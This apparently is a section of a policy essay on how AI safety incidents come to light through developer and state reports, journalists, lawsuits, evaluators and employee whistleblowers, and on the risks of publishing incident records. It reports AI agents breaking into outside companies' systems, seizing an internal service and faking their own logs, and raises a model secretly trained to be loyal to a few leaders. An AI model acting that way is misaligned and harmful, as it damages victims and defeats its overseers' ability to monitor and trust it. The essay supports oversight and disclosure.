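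A victim may also keep quiet to avoid looking careless, or never realise that the intruder was an AI agent. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but these reports aren't public, and the state is required to review only the reports from developers.

### Reporters and courts

News reports can greatly change how the public understands a known incident. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, complains that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents, but also notes that Reuters had just reported a second case, in which OpenAI's agent compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal.

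A reporter who receives an anonymous technical claim first has to find out how the source knows it. Someone who read the test log is a much better source than someone who heard about it secondhand. The reporter can then look for a second person who didn't get the story from the first, ask for documents, and show them to an outside expert. Finally, the reporter asks the company to respond to the specific claim. A reply such as "that test never took place" gives the reporter something new to check, whereas "we take safety seriously" doesn't dispute the claim.

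In 2015, former employees of the blood-testing company Theranos told John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal that its technology didn't work. To check this, he spoke to doctors whose patients had received alarming results, as he describes in *Bad Blood* (2018). He also had his own blood tested by Theranos and by an ordinary laboratory, and some of the results disagreed. A reporter can run similar checks on an AI model that is on sale, but has to rely on people and documents from inside the company if the model is unreleased.

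Courts and prosecutors can demand documents that reporters can only ask for, but they usually act after an incident has become public. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records after the July attack, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena, The Next Web reports. California announced its own investigation in September and sued in November. The public learned the figure of more than 80 losses of control from California's complaint, which also cited alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a code repository, according to IBTimes UK.

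A complaint gives only one side's account, and even the state may not have all the facts. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta said OpenAI had not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents. OpenAI told CBS News that it had worked constructively with his office and would continue to share information. A trial could force more disclosure, but it may take years, and companies often settle before one begins.

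### Where only an employee would do

The table compares these routes with a warning from an employee.

| Route | Speed | Independence from the developer | Detail the public gets | Unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Days to months | None | Potentially the most | If the company chooses |
| Incident report to the state | Days or weeks after discovery | Low, since the developer writes it | Almost none | Yes in California, disputed in the EU |
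| Outside evaluator | Weeks to months | Partial, since it needs access | High, with redactions | By agreement |
| Victim | Days, if it notices | High | Good on the attack, poor on the model | Only after outside harm |
| Press | Days to months | High | Uneven | If somebody talks |
| Lawsuit | Months to years | High | Potentially high | Usually after visible harm |
| Employee | Possibly before any harm | Varies | Limited by confidentiality | Yes |

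If an unreleased model did alarmingly well in a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon, and managers kept using it internally, the company would have no duty to tell the public. Cal OES might get a confidential summary, written by the company, some weeks later. There would be no incident to report and no victim, and an outside evaluator might be working on a different model. A reporter would hear about it only if someone inside the company talked.

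None of the required reports has to mention disagreements in which managers overrule their staff, either. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring months before the July attack. An embedded evaluator might hear about a disagreement like that, but only if staff are free to talk.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to expose. If a few leaders secretly trained a model to be loyal to them, they would still approve the company's reports and could decide what evaluators saw. The few engineers who had worked on the model might be the only people able to reveal the secret. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it can't be enforced until someone discovers that a statement is false.

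Employees can also make the other routes work better. They could tell an evaluator which test to ask for, or tell a regulator what to question in a vague quarterly summary.

### The case against publishing everything

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their agents did and what engineers had asked them to do. Outsiders could then check a company's account against the records. But the July records contained working methods for breaking into computers and, in some cases, for faking an agent's own log. Criminals could copy these methods, and future AI models might learn from them. Delaney and colleagues advise companies to consider that misbehaving systems could read anything the companies publish.

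A list of who can access a model's weights and which checks would detect a theft would also be very useful to a thief. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports under SB 53 out of public records, saying they could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

Publishing every incident could cause false alarms too. Companies and researchers were examining tens of thousands of security incidents in 2026, many of them perhaps trivial, and few readers could pick out the serious ones. A company that had to publish every odd result would also have a reason to look less hard for them.

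Confidential reporting has helped aviation avoid some of these problems. Since 1976 American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. People who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA removes names and identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database, so others can learn what went wrong. Reports about frontier AI would be harder to anonymise, because there are only a handful of developers and readers could often guess which one a report was about.

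Still, the arguments for secrecy mostly apply to details. On 6 July 2026 OpenAI told a software maker about a flaw in its software that OpenAI's agents had used to take over an internal service. Publishing the method that day would have endangered every other company that used the software. But OpenAI could have announced, without naming the software, that its agents had seized control of one of its systems during a test. Hugging Face would then have had five days' warning that such agents existed.
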